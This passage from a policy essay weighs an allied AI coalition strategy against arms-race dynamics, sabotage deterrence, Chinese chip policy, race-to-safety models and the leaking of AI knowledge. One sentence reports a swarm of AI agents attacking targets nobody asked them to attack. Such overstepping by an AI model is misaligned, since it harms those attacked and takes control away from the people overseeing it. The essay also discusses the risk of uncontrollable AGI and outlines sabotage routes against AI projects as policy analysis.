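Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for such a coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He called it an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming RAND paper. A group of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its other benefits with countries that supported them. Amodei hoped that even the adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

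In June 2026 Amodei returned to the idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members of his coalition would "freely share" chips and chipmaking machines among themselves, and work together to ensure they had enough AI cyberdefences, drones and classified compute. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and the proposal has no rule for dividing the cost, so members would have plenty of opportunity to free ride.

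It also relies on the American government to share. Amodei published the essay on 11 June, one day before the government cut off foreign users from his company's best models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

### A race that nobody controls

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark replied to the original proposal within the month, arguing in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that an entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He expects someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially any mental task as well as a person, before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

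His prediction about China is hard to test, because China was already trying to lead. In 2017 its government set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. His point about safety applies no matter who started the race, but it depends on control being as far off as he thinks.

Tegmark proposes that each country adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft, and hold back AGI until someone can show it is safe. But an unsafe drug mostly harms patients in the country that approved it, while an uncontrolled AGI would endanger everyone. AGI safety follows the weakest-link rule, so a country has little reason to hold back unless it expects its rivals to do the same.

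By September 2026 Amodei also wanted to slow AI development. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he still wanted the United States to keep its lead.

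An agreement among allies to build less is very different from an agreement to scale quickly. In Ihori's model, a bloc that makes a commitment first may do best by holding back, but only if its rival believes it. Outside evaluators could make the commitment more believable, although China may not trust evaluators who work inside American companies.

### Sabotage instead of matching

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, had already answered that China would attack the American project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

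Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival would respond to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence first with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. It could then hack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the site. Moving the computers underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. A coalition open to new members looks less like a monopoly, but a rival may feel just as threatened by the military superiority that Amodei wants, however many countries share it.

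The arms race models leave out sabotage because they only let a rival respond by building. Suppose a rival refuses to fall behind. Matching the coalition costs it 1 per unit of the coalition's lead, and sabotage costs it 50 in total, including the risk of war. It would match a lead of 40 but choose sabotage at a lead of 60. If export controls doubled the cost of matching, it would choose sabotage at any lead above 25. Effective controls could therefore make sabotage more likely.

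*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence of this kind, unlike a race, slows both sides down. It also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

Sabotage also creates burdens that don't appear in any budget. The country that hosts a coalition's largest data centre bears the risk of an attack on behalf of all the members, as the Gulf states learned when Iran struck Amazon's sites there. Sabotage is a best-shot good among the coalition's enemies because one successful attack would protect all of them, so each has some reason to leave the attack to another.

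### What China has done

China has responded to foreign controls, but it was building up its chip industry long before 2022:

| Date | Chinese measure | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | First national chip fund, about 139 billion yuan | No comparable foreign controls |
| May 2015 | "Made in China 2025", with a goal of making 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025 | No comparable foreign controls |
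| October 2019 | Second chip fund, about 204 billion yuan | American restrictions on Huawei |
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls |
| May 2024 | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | American, Japanese and Dutch controls |
| December 2024 | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The United States had widened its controls the day before |
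| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | New American tariffs |
| October 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls, some covering goods made abroad | The United States had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries |

China's restrictions on metals are the clearest reactions. It announced the gallium and germanium licences days after the Dutch published their rules, and imposed its December 2024 ban one day after new US controls. Under a truce in November 2025, China suspended the ban and the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. China also introduced licences in April 2025, but in response to tariffs.

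China makes nearly all the world's raw gallium, so it can harm the allies by withholding exports, without building anything, and can choose which ally to target. Its December 2024 export ban applied only to the United States, although Japan and the Netherlands also had chip controls. If China rewards allies that do less, its retaliation gives them another reason to free ride.

The chip funds are harder to interpret. The second was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan, so only about 44 billion yuan of the actual fund, or an eighth, is above the earlier trend. This estimate of the reaction to the controls is very rough because it rests on three data points, and American pressure on Huawei may already have enlarged the second fund.

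China's chip production has also grown, from 324 billion in 2022 to 451 billion in 2024 by official count, though 2022 was a weak year and most of these chips were older types. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without EUV machines.

AI chips are scarcer. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a projection that Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share can fall while its output grows because Nvidia's output is growing faster. The projection leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and smuggled chips. Anthropic, which cited it, competes with Chinese developers and favours tighter controls.

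Relaxing the export controls has not reversed China's effort to build its own chip industry. In the summer of 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. They might have done so because China wanted its own industry anyway or because the controls had convinced it that American supplies were unreliable, and their response alone doesn't show which.

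### Which effect is larger?

Members of an allied AI coalition that can use each other's compute may build less of it, which gives China less reason to expand its own. If members instead agree to build more, China may build more as well.

Suppose three equal allies each stop buying compute when another unit is worth just its cost to the buyer. That unit is then worth three times its cost to the coalition. If the rival matches a fraction ρ of it, and rival compute does as much harm as allied compute does good, the coalition keeps only 1 − ρ of the benefit. A small agreed increase pays if

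3(1 − ρ) > 1

so the rival must match less than two-thirds of it. In the earlier example of two military blocs with a security weight of 0.5, the rival matched three-quarters, which is why the agreement backfired.

When one ally does nearly all the buying, an agreed increase is worthwhile for the alliance only if the fraction the rival matches is smaller than the other allies' combined share of the benefits. The United States earns about 46% of the combined income of the US and its allies. If income measures benefits, an agreed increase would be worthwhile as long as China matched less than 54% of it.

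For AI chips, China is probably well below that for now. Even if Huawei doubled its output in response to an allied build-up, the added computing power would equal only about 4% of Nvidia's. Anthropic similarly argues that the allies mainly need to avoid squandering their existing lead. But ρ could rise as Chinese factories improve, and a comparison of compute alone leaves out mineral bans, theft and sabotage.

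To know which effect is larger, researchers would have to measure how much each ally cuts its own compute when another adds some, and how much China adds when the coalition does. They would also need to know how much each unit of Chinese compute reduces the allies' security. Estimates of national compute based on customs records begin in 2022, so they cover far too few years for the statistical tests that economists have applied to NATO. A more practical approach might be to compare China's support for chips with its support for industries that the allies don't restrict, before and after each new control.

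### Compute that pays for itself

The fatigue term in Richardson's model has a minus sign because the model assumes that arms are a drain on the country that buys them. Data centres, however, earn money, and if the profits from existing compute pay for more, the fatigue coefficient can turn negative and compute grows even without a rival. With a = −0.3 and no fear or grievance, compute doubles about every 28 months.

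American and Chinese companies would keep building for their customers if the two governments ended their rivalry, and they might stop if investors lost confidence, even while the rivalry was bitter. Rapid growth on both sides is therefore weak evidence of an arms race, and neither government can fully control the pace.

### A lead instead of a stock

Military strength depends mostly on how much a country has, but with AI, being ahead may matter more. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration pursued a policy of containing China partly because of a belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this zero-sum view, and Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Military power also depends on factories,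 energy and engineers, which a slightly better model does not replace.

If the lead decides the outcome, a coalition's capability follows the best-shot rule. A second-best allied model adds little, so most members would do better to contribute electricity, machines or testing than to build their own models.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) provides the usual model of such a race. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams.

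When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake a leader with safety s by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The leader's safety therefore can't exceed Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's maximum safety is 0.25. If allies pool their capability and double the lead, the maximum rises to 0.5.

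This supports Amodei's hope that a lead can give developers time for safety. But pooling can reduce safety if the allied teams still compete. If two companies have an enmity of 0.4 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.5. If the coalition makes the leader share its methods and the gap falls to 0.05, that limit falls to 0.125. Merging the teams avoids this because it removes a competitor.

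Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that risk increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In a later model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, presented in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, such information can raise or lower the risk, depending on the conditions. Neither model includes burden-sharing, in which allies decide how much to pay towards a common capability.

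### Knowledge that leaks

Published research, stolen secrets and widely available models all help rivals catch up in AI, whereas tanks help an enemy only if it captures them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated the gap between the best closed models that the public can use and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

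The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, or about 53 days counting from the launch of its online service in October. Using a different measure, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Neither measure gives the exact gap between the two countries, because companies on both sides may have better unreleased models.

The contribution of American models to China's progress is disputed. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot attributes the gains of its earlier Kimi K3 to its own designs. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the columnist 佘 notes that K3.1 Pro appeared after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and takes this as evidence that Chinese models do not depend on it. The timing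 counts against the strongest accusations, but the defences may have been incomplete, and Moonshot could have gathered useful answers before they were in place.

A small model shows why leaks matter so much. Suppose the coalition's best model improves by 24 points a year and China's would improve by 12 through its own work. Leaks also close the gap between them at a rate of 1.5 times the gap per year. The gap G changes at the rate

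dG/dt = 24 − 12 − 1.5G

and settles at 8 points, or four months of the coalition's progress. If the coalition doubles its speed, its lead grows to six months. If it halves the leaks instead, the lead grows to eight months. And if China made no progress of its own and relied entirely on leaks, a faster coalition would gain no time at all, because the leaks would speed up along with it.

In this respect the rival is a free rider too. The more it can learn from the coalition, the less it has to spend on research, which is the opposite of the reaction Richardson described.

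Allies can also use a rival's models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice as far as China's K3.1 Pro. An ally that fears losing access to American models can therefore get its best permanent substitute from China. This gives the ally less reason to contribute in exchange for a place in the coalition, though it would have to check the Chinese model for hidden flaws before trusting it with anything important.
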